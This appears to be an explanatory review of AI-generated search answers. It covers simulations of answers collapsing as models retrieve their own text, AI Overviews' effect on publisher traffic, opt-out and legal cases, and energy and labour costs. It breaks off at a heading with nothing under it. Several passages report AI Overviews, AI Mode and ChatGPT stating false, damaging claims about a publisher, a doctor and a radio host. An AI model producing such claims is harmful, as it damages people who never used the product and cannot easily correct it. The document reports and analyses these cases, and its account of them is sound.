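Druck and Smith tested 1,019 questions in 1,528 runs, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. About four fifths of the questions asked the models to compare named things, such as products or restaurants. They counted the answers to these questions as collapsed when all ten in a round named the same things. For the other questions, such as "How can I improve my personal branding?", they counted the answers as collapsed when every pair they sampled said essentially the same thing. By these definitions, about 8% of the runs had collapsed at the start and 79.6% had by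 the end.

They used three designs, which they compared directly on 158 questions:

| Design | What happened in each round | Comparisons collapsed, start → end | Other questions collapsed, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | The model's own articles replaced every page | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | One of its articles replaced one page | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | One of its articles joined a pool that the system searched | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

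The Search design is the most realistic because the original pages stay available and compete with the new articles. It still produced collapse in about three quarters of the runs. In the Replace One design, a single article collapsed 23% of the comparison questions, compared with 29% when the model's articles replaced every page at once.

As a control, Druck and Smith ran the simulation without adding any of the model's own articles. The answers varied from round to round as usual but didn't collapse, so asking the same question repeatedly wasn't enough to make them converge.

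### Do models prefer their own text?

A single article could have such a large effect because the model relied on it heavily. In the second round of Replace One, the model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for original web pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% for those it classed as human-written.

To test whether the model's own articles were simply better, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, then compared only pages with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among these pages, the model still cited 38.2% of its own 75 articles but only 13.3% of the 118 original pages. In a regression that included all eight scores, being the model's own work raised the citation rate by 26 percentage points, while being AI-generated made no difference.

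This is good evidence that the model favoured its own articles, but it doesn't show that the model recognised its own writing. Each article expanded an answer to the same question, based on much the same pages, so it probably matched what the model was about to write, and any writer might cite such a page first. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of agreement from that of style. They suggest adding an article with a different answer, or one by another model. If the model cited the other model's article just as often, self-preference would be the wrong explanation.

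### How far the simulations apply

Druck and Smith gave the model articles it had written to answer the same question in every run, which would rarely happen on the real web. Generated articles on the web should also vary more than those in the experiment, because people use different models and give them different instructions. Druck and Smith didn't test whether a model's answers collapse when it retrieves pages written by another model.

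Druck and Smith also added no new human-written pages. Real streamers gain and lose viewers, and people write about it, which would give a search system fresh material. Research on training suggests this could matter a lot, since keeping some human text in the training data greatly reduced the damage. They left new pages out because including them would have required too many assumptions, such as how quickly people publish and how highly their pages rank.

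Most of their questions were matters of opinion. They excluded factual questions, for which readers should want identical answers. A question like "Who are the best Twitch streamers?" has no correct answer, so losing variety doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. But readers would see a partly random selection presented as a consensus, and people or businesses left out of it would be harder to find.

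Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the marketing firm that also counts AI-written articles. Companies pay such firms to help them appear in generated answers, so Graphite benefits if its customers fear disappearing from those answers. But Druck and Smith published their raw data, tried to make the test fair by turning answers into full articles, and didn't claim that collapse is already happening online. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used and may behave differently.

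### Evidence from the real web

Search systems retrieve AI-generated pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that at least 7% of the pages ChatGPT cited were AI-generated, while Druck and Smith put the share at 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since Druck and Smith mostly asked for the best product or business, which marketers write many articles about. They also used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and AI writing.

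Neither figure shows a feedback loop, because a detector can't identify which model wrote a page or whether the page repeats an earlier answer. Xu and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews for the same query change a lot from day to day, which is some evidence against collapse so far. But they studied trending searches, and answers about the news should change. Two answers can also use different words and links but recommend the same five products.

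To find out whether the loop is operating, researchers would need to ask a fixed set of questions many times each month and save every answer and every page it cites. They could then look for this sequence:

1. A generated answer contains a distinctive detail that appears nowhere else on the web, ideally a mistake.
2. New pages repeat that detail.
3. Later answers cite those pages.
4. Answers to that question become more alike, while answers to similar questions without such pages don't.

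Shared mistakes are the best way to trace generated text because two writers are unlikely to invent the same one independently. OpenAI and Google could trace it more easily than outsiders by comparing cited pages with any records they keep of their models' output. They could also run an experiment in which a random half of searches exclude pages that closely match their models' earlier answers. If answers in the other half became less varied over several months, the difference between the two halves would show how much those pages contributed to the decline.

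## What happens to the sites that supply the information?

For most of the web's history, sites let search engines copy their pages for free and got visitors in return. Publishers earned money from those visitors through advertising and subscriptions, and search engines had a constant supply of new pages to list. Some evidence suggests that publishers benefited from this arrangement. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) describes research by Susan Athey and co-authors on Spain, where overall news reading fell by roughly 20% after Google shut its news service there in December 2014.

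A generated answer draws on web pages but gives people less reason to open them. Marketers call a search in which the user opens no results a *zero-click search*. The research firm SparkToro estimates that in the first four months of 2026, as many as 68% of American Google searches ended without a visit to another site, according to UCLA Anderson Review. AI Overviews can't be responsible for all of these, because people were already getting the weather and football scores from the results page. To measure how many clicks Overviews remove, researchers need to compare searches that differ only in whether an Overview appears.

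### An experiment with hidden Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, made that comparison with 1,065 Americans recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a random group of 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. For the remaining 295, the extension sent every search to AI Mode.

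Chance decided who saw Overviews, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the Overviews themselves. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an Overview to someone in the hidden group. This happened on about 42% of searches, and it let the researchers compare the same kinds of search in both groups:

| Average result | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
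| Clicks to other sites per search, if Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches, if Google produced an Overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to other sites per search, if it didn't | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches, if it didn't | 50% | 47% |

When an Overview appeared, people made 38% fewer clicks to other sites, and zero-click searches were 33% more common. On searches without an Overview, the two groups behaved much the same, which suggests that the extension didn't change their habits in other ways. PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision of the paper puts these figures at 39.8% and 34.5%.

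The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. In those searches, the first ordinary result got about half as many clicks as it did in the group whose Overviews were hidden. Marketing firms have published larger estimates, such as Ahrefs's 58% fall for top-ranked pages, but they compared different searches or different periods, so other differences may explain part of the fall.

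The 38% applies only to searches that produce an Overview. Over the full two weeks, people who saw Overviews clicked through to other sites about 51 times on average, 15% less often than people who didn't see them, who clicked through about 60 times. That difference will grow if Google shows Overviews more often.

The random assignment makes this the best evidence of cause, but the participants weren't typical of Google users. They used Chrome on a desktop computer, took paid surveys and agreed to let researchers record their browsing. An Overview fills more of the screen on a phone, so the effect could be larger there. The experiment also lasted only two weeks and didn't measure publishers' revenue.

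People in both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4 out of 5, and gave similar ratings for the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors from publishers without measurably improving the experience of searching. The ratings are limited evidence that Overviews don't help searchers, because over 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure, and a general rating after two weeks could easily miss time savings like those in the car-choice experiment.

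People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 in the control group, and were much less satisfied. But many of them uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed may not be representative. People who choose AI Mode themselves may also like it better than people assigned to it.

### Wikipedia in three languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated how Overviews affected traffic to Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes the number of visits each article gets from search engines, but not the visitors' countries, so the researchers used language as a proxy for country. Google gave Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but didn't introduce them in Germany or France that year. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while the German and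 French editions have mostly European readers.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. Across 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, the averages were:

| Edition | Monthly search visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
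| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

German traffic fell even though German readers had no Overviews, so English traffic would probably have fallen anyway. Dividing the share of English visits that remained by the German share gives the extra fall:

0.843 / 0.892 ≈ 0.945

English articles therefore got about 5.5% fewer search visits than if they had followed the German trend. A similar comparison with 530,873 French articles gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of their study reported a fall of about 15%. Other papers still quote that figure, but the October 2026 version replaces it.

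The estimate is right only if English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without Overviews. The American presidential election probably brought extra readers to English articles in autumn 2024, which would hide part of the loss. If English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did, the estimate would instead include some visits lost to ChatGPT.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested the assumption by pretending that Overviews had arrived in March 2024, and found no significant gap. In another, less reassuring test, the result holds if the two trends would have diverged after May by up to 40% of the largest change before May, but it may not hold if they would have diverged further. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of language and is less certain than its direction.

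Wikipedia's loss of about 5% is compatible with the 38% in the experiment, because the experiment's figure covers only searches that produced an Overview. The Wikipedia figure covers search visits from every country, and most of those searches wouldn't have produced one in 2024.

### More comments on Reddit

Zhang and colleagues found that Overviews increased activity on Reddit, a large discussion site. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but doesn't allow Overviews to cite them, so the researchers used 34,329 of them as a comparison group for 70,683 general communities. After Google extended Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%, both relative to the adult ones.

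Their explanation is that some answers are easier to summarise than others. An Overview can fully answer "What is the capital of France?", so nobody needs to visit the source, but it can't fully answer "What is it like to live in Paris?", and the few opinions it quotes may lead people to a discussion they wouldn't otherwise have found. The gain in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities built around opinions and experiences as in those built around facts. After AI Mode launched worldwide in August 2025, this difference disappeared for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of commenters, perhaps because people could ask Google follow-up questions.

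Adult communities are an imperfect comparison, because they had far fewer comments to begin with and attract different people. General communities gained about nine comments a day and adult ones lost about three, so over a quarter of the estimated effect comes from a decline in communities that Overviews don't cite. That decline may have had nothing to do with Google.

Few other sites can expect the same results as Reddit, which has had a data-sharing agreement with Google and is cited in Overviews more than almost any other site. Zhang and colleagues also measured comments rather than visits, and found no clear change in the number of new posts.

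### Google's reply

Google has said the total number of clicks it sends to websites is stable, and that the clicks people make after seeing an Overview are of higher quality. PPC Land quotes Nick Fox, a Google vice-president, as saying in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

A stable total is consistent with the experiment. If Overviews lead each person to click 15% less, the total will stay level as long as clicks grow by about 17% for other reasons, such as new users. Google credits its AI features with making people search more, but the experiment can't confirm this. People who saw Overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks and the others made about 93, a difference well within the margin of error. The total could also stay level while some sites lose many clicks and others, such as Reddit, gain them.

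The claim about quality is easier to test. If Overviews mainly prevented pointless clicks, the remaining clicks would be better on average than those of people who saw no Overviews. Agarwal and Sen found no such difference. People in both groups spent about the same time on the page and were about equally likely to leave a site within ten seconds or go back to the results. Google also says that visitors who saw Overviews are more likely to buy something, but the experiment didn't measure purchases.

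Google could settle most of this dispute by hiding Overviews from a small random group of users for a year, then publishing the number of searches and the number of clicks to each type of site for users with and without Overviews, by country and device. Publishers could add how many visitors from each group subscribed or bought something. Without these figures, each side can cite accurate numbers that don't refute the other side's claims.

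### Do fewer visitors lead to less new material?

A site that loses visitors may publish less, which would eventually leave search systems with less to draw on. Researchers have measured the loss of clicks, but most of the evidence on lost revenue comes from publishers. Nobody has yet shown that AI Overviews reduce the amount of new material on the web.

Xu and colleagues found that at least half of the pages that Overviews cite carry display advertising, so sites that lose visits often lose income too. They also cite a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next, in which the typical publisher had 10% fewer visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D shut down after losing 90% of its traffic.

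These are the worst cases, and the sites' own explanations may be wrong. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but Google launched Overviews only in the last of those three years. Wikipedia carries no adverts, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used assumed advertising rates to estimate that a site with ordinary adverts would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month if it lost as many visits as Wikipedia did.

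Newspapers haven't clearly cut back. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that visits from search held steady after ChatGPT's launch and fell only after May 2024, when Google introduced Overviews. Google also changed its ranking system that August, which makes the cause harder to identify. Editorial jobs made up a growing share of publishers' new vacancies. Publishers didn't put out more text, but they added images and interactive features, which a chatbot can't easily copy. But most of the analysis stops in May 2024, so it can't show how newsrooms responded to Overviews.

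The clearest drop in contributions was at Stack Overflow, a programming site. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Maria del Rio-Chanona and co-authors that the number of questions there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer stays in a private conversation where nobody else can find it. But questions often repeat earlier ones, so losing a quarter of them doesn't necessarily mean losing a quarter of the useful answers. Another team found no comparable fall on Reddit and attributed this to stronger social ties there.

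The evidence on Wikipedia's volunteers is weaker. Research described by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that popular articles similar to ChatGPT's output lost more readers after its launch than other articles did, but there was less evidence of a drop in editing. Older studies suggest that volunteers are more willing to write for a bigger audience, so a 5% fall in search visits could discourage some of them, though nobody has measured whether it has.

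### Opting out

In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews without losing their place in the ordinary results. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) reports that the order also covers AI Mode and Discover, Google's personalised feed for phones. Google must credit publishers with clear links when it uses their material, and must let them refuse to have that material used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Google has nine months to comply.

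Google began testing the control with a limited number of British sites and said it would gradually offer it worldwide. It also plans a dashboard that shows publishers which of their pages appear in AI results. According to MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026), the CMA suggested that its move would put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate payment with Google.

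A single publisher may gain little by opting out. If 20 newspapers cover the same story and one withdraws, Google can write the Overview from the other 19. The newspaper that withdrew loses its link in the Overview but keeps its ordinary result below. The lost link may not have brought many readers, since Agarwal and Sen found that links in Overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks. But each newspaper still has some reason to stay in while the others do, even if all of them would be better off leaving together. Opting out makes more sense for a site with information that nobody else has.

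Publishers' earlier attempts to block AI companies are a discouraging precedent. About three quarters of the top publishers told the companies' crawlers to stay away, mostly in 2023. Zhao and Berman found that visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a publisher did this, compared with publishers that hadn't. They found a similar fall in a smaller dataset covering only human visitors, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure of. Publishers also chose when to block, and some may have done so because they already expected to lose readers.

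### Competition cases

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI. In summer 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new AI search opt-out. The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the Commission asked whether they planned to use it and what commercial factors would influence their decision. Their answers may show whether the opt-out is a real choice.

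Five French publishing organisations added a complaint on 29 October, three months after Overviews arrived in France. They object that Google uses their work in features likely to replace visits to their sites, without giving them effective control. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement includes no traffic figures. The investigation could lead to binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

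A separate European case ended in July 2026 with a €460 million fine for Google, which had favoured its own services, such as flight and hotel search, in its rankings. That decision doesn't cover AI Overviews, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). In the United States, Penske Media sued Google in September 2025, alleging that it coerces publishers into supplying material for AI without payment while cutting the traffic they depend on.

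### Licences and copyright

Google could also pay for what it uses. A licence would replace some lost advertising income, but Agarwal and Sen argue that it wouldn't replace the chance to turn a casual visitor into a subscriber. It could also make publishers dependent on Google. Large publishers can negotiate licences but small blogs have little to bargain with, so the money might go to the sites that need it least. Paying for each citation would reach more sites, but it wouldn't bring back their readers.

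Copyright law could force companies to negotiate, but American courts have so far ruled mainly on the use of texts for training. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, which means it needed no permission. One of the judges added that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a legal search service's case summaries to train a competing tool. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI.

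These rulings don't settle whether a search engine may summarise an article it has just retrieved. *The New York Times* has sued the AI search company Perplexity over that kind of use. American courts consider whether a copy harms the market for the original, so evidence that Overviews replace visits could matter. Agarwal and Sen note that their experiment doesn't show that any particular summary breaks the law.

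### Moving the Overview

Google could also send publishers more visitors by changing its results page. Agarwal and Sen recommend more prominent links to sources and experiments with different layouts. In their study, Overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect on clicks, so Google could try moving them down. But Google may already place Overviews lower for searches where people would have clicked anyway. A trial that randomly placed the same Overview above or below the first three results would show whether moving it down brings visitors back.

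## What do generated answers cost, and who pays?

Generated answers harm others besides the publishers who lose visitors. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, Shah and Bender count the energy and water that language models use, the data that developers take without consent, and the labelling work they outsource to poorly paid workers. They also ask what people can do when a system shows others false information about them. A short answer now uses very little energy, though a long search by an agent can use many times more. A false answer can do far greater harm to its subject, and in 2026 German courts began to hold Google responsible for such answers.

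### Energy for one answer

The extra energy that generated answers use in a year is roughly:

E = N × e + T − R × q

N is the number of answers, e is the average energy per answer, and T is the answers' share of the energy used to train the model. R is the number of ordinary searches that people no longer make, and q is the energy per search.

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, give the most detailed figure for e. They measured the power that Google's machines drew while running the Gemini app and divided it by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as a television uses in nine seconds:

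- 0.14 Wh for the AI chips
- 0.06 Wh for ordinary processors and memory
- 0.02 Wh for idle machines kept ready for busy periods
- 0.02 Wh for cooling and other overheads

Published estimates of the energy used per prompt differ partly because researchers include different things. Counting only the chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres, would give 0.10 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 Wh in June 2025, but didn't explain what that covered.

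The formula uses a mean, but Google's figure is a median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use far more energy than the rest. Suppose nine in ten prompts use 0.24 Wh each and the tenth uses ten times as much. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.46 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would therefore leave out almost half the energy.

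Google's figure also leaves out training. If training a model took 50 gigawatt-hours (an assumed number) and the model then gave a billion answers a day for a year, training would add about 0.14 watt-hours to each answer.

The energy saved by replacing searches is harder to estimate. In a 2009 blog post, *Powering a Google search*, Google estimated that an ordinary search used about 0.3 Wh, but that figure is too old to rely on. AI Overviews probably save close to nothing, because Google still runs the ordinary search to find pages. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw Overviews made about as many searches as people who didn't. A chatbot that answers from memory, however, could replace a search completely.

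If generating an answer takes a mean of 0.46 Wh, training adds 0.14 Wh per answer, and the answer replaces no searches, the total is about 0.6 Wh. That is two and a half times the published median, but only enough to run a television for about 20 seconds.

### Long reasoning and agents

A model that reasons at length writes much more text than the reader sees, and an agent may call the model dozens of times. The table starts from Google's median, leaves out training, and uses illustrative rather than measured multiples. The last column compares each total with the 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) that the world's data centres used in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026).

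| Kind of answer | Energy per answer | A billion a day for a year | Share of data centre electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.24 Wh | 0.09 TWh | 0.02% |
| Long reasoning, ten times the work | 2.4 Wh | 0.9 TWh | 0.2% |
| Agent that makes 50 model calls | 12 Wh | 4.4 TWh | 0.9% |

The agent's answer uses as much energy as seven minutes of television. That is very little for a report that saves someone an afternoon. The energy use would matter more if companies used agents for every lookup, or if agents ran in the background all day for people who rarely read the results.

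### Falling costs and rising demand

Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly because the models became more efficient. That implies about 8 Wh per prompt in May 2024, the month Google launched AI Overviews. Critics at the time often relied on Alex de Vries's 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh, which may have been too low for Gemini in early 2024, although it now looks far too high.

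Prices have fallen too. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, since it also covers chips and profit. The estimate also holds the score fixed, whereas companies often spend the savings on better answers.

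Whether the total rises depends on three things:

new total / old total = growth in answers × growth in work per answer / efficiency gain

If people ask for three times as many answers and each takes five times as much computation, a 33-fold efficiency gain still cuts total energy use by more than half. If each answer takes 50 times as much computation, energy use rises to about 4.5 times its original level.

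So far, efficiency gains haven't stopped data centres from using more electricity. The International Energy Agency expects them to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable reported the projection in November 2026). Those facilities are also used to train models and generate code and videos. Google hasn't published how many AI Overviews it generates or how much energy each one uses on average, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the growth comes from search.

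The environmental objection that critics raised between 2021 and 2024 was reasonable then, but it no longer holds for a single short answer and is a weak reason to avoid asking a chatbot a question. It is still a serious objection to the growth of AI as a whole, though ordinary search answers are probably a small part of that growth unless agents become the normal way to search.

### Carbon and water

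Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the median prompt emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. They multiplied the prompt's electricity use by 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which gives 0.023 grams, and added 0.010 grams, mainly for making the hardware. The 94-gram figure is lowered by credit for clean energy that Google buys. The grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, and using that average would roughly triple the result to 0.09 grams. Both results are tiny for one prompt, but the choice of figure matters when a company reports its total emissions.

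For water, the calculation is:

water = (total energy − overhead energy) × 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour

The result is about 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt, or five drops. A billion such prompts a day would use 260,000 litres, about a tenth of an Olympic swimming pool.

Other estimates of water use are far higher. Pengfei Li and co-authors put GPT-3 at 10 to 50 millilitres per response, and the French developer Mistral AI reported 45 millilitres for a typical response from its chatbot. The models and methods differ, and Google's figure covers only cooling at its data centres, not the water that power stations use.

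A global average also doesn't show where the water comes from. Evaporating a litre matters more in a dry region than in a wet one, and it affects the people who live there whether or not they use the product. Google plans to use air cooling for new data centres in the most water-stressed places, which saves local water but can take more electricity.

### Labour and data

Developers rely partly on human labelling to make chatbots safe to use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or label a model's outputs, and training then favours the outputs they prefer. People have to read a lot of abusive text to teach a system to avoid it. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* cites investigations by Billy Perrigo, Karen Hao, Josh Dzieza and others, who found that companies outsource much of this work to poorly paid people in countries such as Kenya.

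Perrigo's 2023 investigation for *Time* reported that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI's contracts with their employer, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour and were worth about $200,000 in total. Spread over a billion answers, the contracts come to 0.02 cents per answer. This makes the cost look negligible, although a small group of people bore nearly all of the harm. Hourly pay, hours of exposure to disturbing material and access to psychological care would be better measures.

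The *Time* figures are for work done in 2021 and 2022, so they don't show what labellers earn now. Developers also train models on problems that a program can score. This needs less human labelling, but it isn't clear how much disturbing work it has replaced. Search companies also employ contractors to judge ordinary search results, so only the additional work can be attributed to generated answers.

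Shah and Bender object that developers collect huge datasets "without consent, credit, or compensation". A company could provide one of these without the others. A link in an AI Overview gives a writer credit but no payment, and it gives no credit for text the model learned from in training. An opt-out gives publishers some control over future use, but the company still assumes they consent until they object.

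The cost of using data is hard to estimate because most of the data never had a price. The Rio Times reports that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books won final approval in July 2026. The settlement puts a value on one kind of infringement, but it doesn't help the author of an old forum post, whose contribution to any one answer would be almost impossible to measure.

### A false answer about somebody else

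Unlike the person who chose to ask, the subject of a wrong answer may never have used the product and may not know the answer exists. The publisher that Google's AI Overviews confused with suspected fraudsters was in this position, and its case produced the most detailed ruling so far on who is responsible.

The judgment, LG München I (2026), comes from one of Munich's regional courts. When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Accepting the suggestion produced an Overview that began with "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about another company, didn't mention the publisher.

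The publisher and a related company complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The Overview later changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

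### Why the Munich court held Google responsible

German law distinguishes between someone who directly causes a violation and someone who only contributes to it. A search engine that lists other people's pages usually has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained in 2018 that this is mainly because people couldn't use the web without search engines and because a search company can't easily investigate claims by authors it has no contact with.

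LG München I decided that neither reason applies to an AI Overview. People can find pages without one, and Google can check an Overview against the pages it draws on without contacting anybody. The Overview in this case had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so the court treated the text as Google's own statement and held the company directly liable.

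Google argued that people could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement isn't acceptable just because further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, since many people read only the front page. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

Another argument was that if Google weren't responsible for the invented connection to the suspected fraudsters, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, because the claim didn't appear on any of the linked sites.

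Links to a real source may not protect Google either. Some of the accusations, such as claims that the publisher ignored letters and demanded payment twice, may have come from customer reviews. The court banned them anyway, because they could seriously damage a business and Google hadn't shown that they were true.

The court accepted that freedom of expression protects Google in principle, but gave that protection limited weight because an algorithm had produced the text, so the text didn't express anyone's conviction. The court saw the Overview mainly as a commercial service.

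The publisher won only part of its case. The court refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a certain debt collector, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to make Google prove it and the publisher hadn't shown it was false. The court also didn't decide whether Google must check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained.

Google must pay 80% of the court costs and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The ruling is an interim injunction that wasn't yet final in June, when Google planned to appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Google repeated in its response that "people can dig deeper and verify" (The Decoder, 2026, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*). People can do this, but in the Pew study they clicked a source in the Overview on only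 about 1% of visits. Even if the true rate is several times higher, the evidence supports the court's view of how people read more than Google's.

### Other German cases

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how a regional court in Aachen applied the same reasoning to AI Mode on 24 September 2026. A doctor had left his post at a university hospital in June. In August a colleague told him that searching for his name with the German word for "suspension" produced a detailed account of his supposed suspension, criminal conviction and employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor.

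The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter in September didn't help either. Less than four weeks after he learned of the problem, the court issued an interim order against three versions of the text. It found that Google could easily have checked, because its own AI would have detected the error if given the doctor's objections. That finding is optimistic about language models in general, but comparing two professors' biographies is fairly easy.

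A Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case, LG Berlin II (2026). A perfume company objected that Google's AI answers named its brands alongside cheaper "scent twins" and linked to the sellers. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court didn't consider this Google's own use of the trademarks, because users would see the text as a search format, Google doesn't sell perfume, and the answers closely followed the linked results.

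The Munich and Berlin rulings are compatible because trademark use and damaging claims raise different legal questions. Both give Google a reason to stay close to its sources, though the customer reviews in the Munich case show that this won't always be enough. *Lawsuit against Google AI*, from heise online, reports that a Frankfurt court considers false AI answers a potential obstacle to competition, so businesses could also use antitrust law against such answers.

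### American defamation cases

American law makes it harder to hold a provider responsible. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist found out this was wrong and didn't publish it.

The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the reply as fact, partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. The Munich court rejected a similar argument about readers, and German law doesn't require fault for an order to stop a false statement. The facts also differed, because ChatGPT gave its reply to one sceptical journalist, whereas Google's autocomplete led people towards the false Overview.

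Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely stated the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company says it lost customers as a result. In the United States, a private business suing for defamation usually has to prove at least negligence, so it matters what Google knew and how it responded to complaints.

Section 230, a federal law, also shields American websites from liability for information somebody else provides. The Munich reasoning suggests that this protection shouldn't cover a generated answer, because the company's own system writes it, but *Walters* didn't settle that question.

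### How liability changes the incentives

Suppose one answer in a million seriously defames someone and does €10,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is one cent per answer. If a check costs 0.1 cents per answer and prevents half of these errors, it prevents 0.5 cents of harm per answer, five times its cost. A company that doesn't pay for the harm would lose money by adding the check, unless errors drive away users. If the company had to compensate victims in full, the check would save it 0.4 cents per answer.

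The German orders require Google to stop repeating particular statements, but they don't compensate the publisher or the doctor for harm already done. The victims also had to discover the answers, save evidence, complain and hire lawyers. Someone who never learns that an AI answer is why employers have stopped calling can't do any of that. AI answers also change from one search to the next, so a victim who looks may see a harmless version.

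Damages under American law could cover past losses, but only for people who can prove fault. A rule that required companies to correct errors quickly, and to compensate people whose well-founded complaints they ignore, would cover more of the harm. It would also give companies a reason to maintain a working complaints process, which neither the publisher nor the doctor found.

Liability can also make companies too cautious. A provider might suppress accurate warnings about a fraudster because checking each complaint costs more than deleting the answer. For searches that combine a name with words such as "scam" or "conviction", Google could avoid much of the risk by showing only links. Readers would lose the summary, but they could still find the warnings and see who published them.

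## What should be known before such a system is deployed?

Courts usually deal with a false answer after it has harmed someone. Shah and Bender want researchers to learn much more about generated answers before companies release them to the public, and *Envisioning Information Access Systems* lists thirteen questions to start with. Later work has partly answered about half of them. Some would take decades to answer fully, so no company could wait for all thirteen. But a company could run a serious safety test on answers about one topic, such as health, in a few months and for very little money.

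### Thirteen research questions

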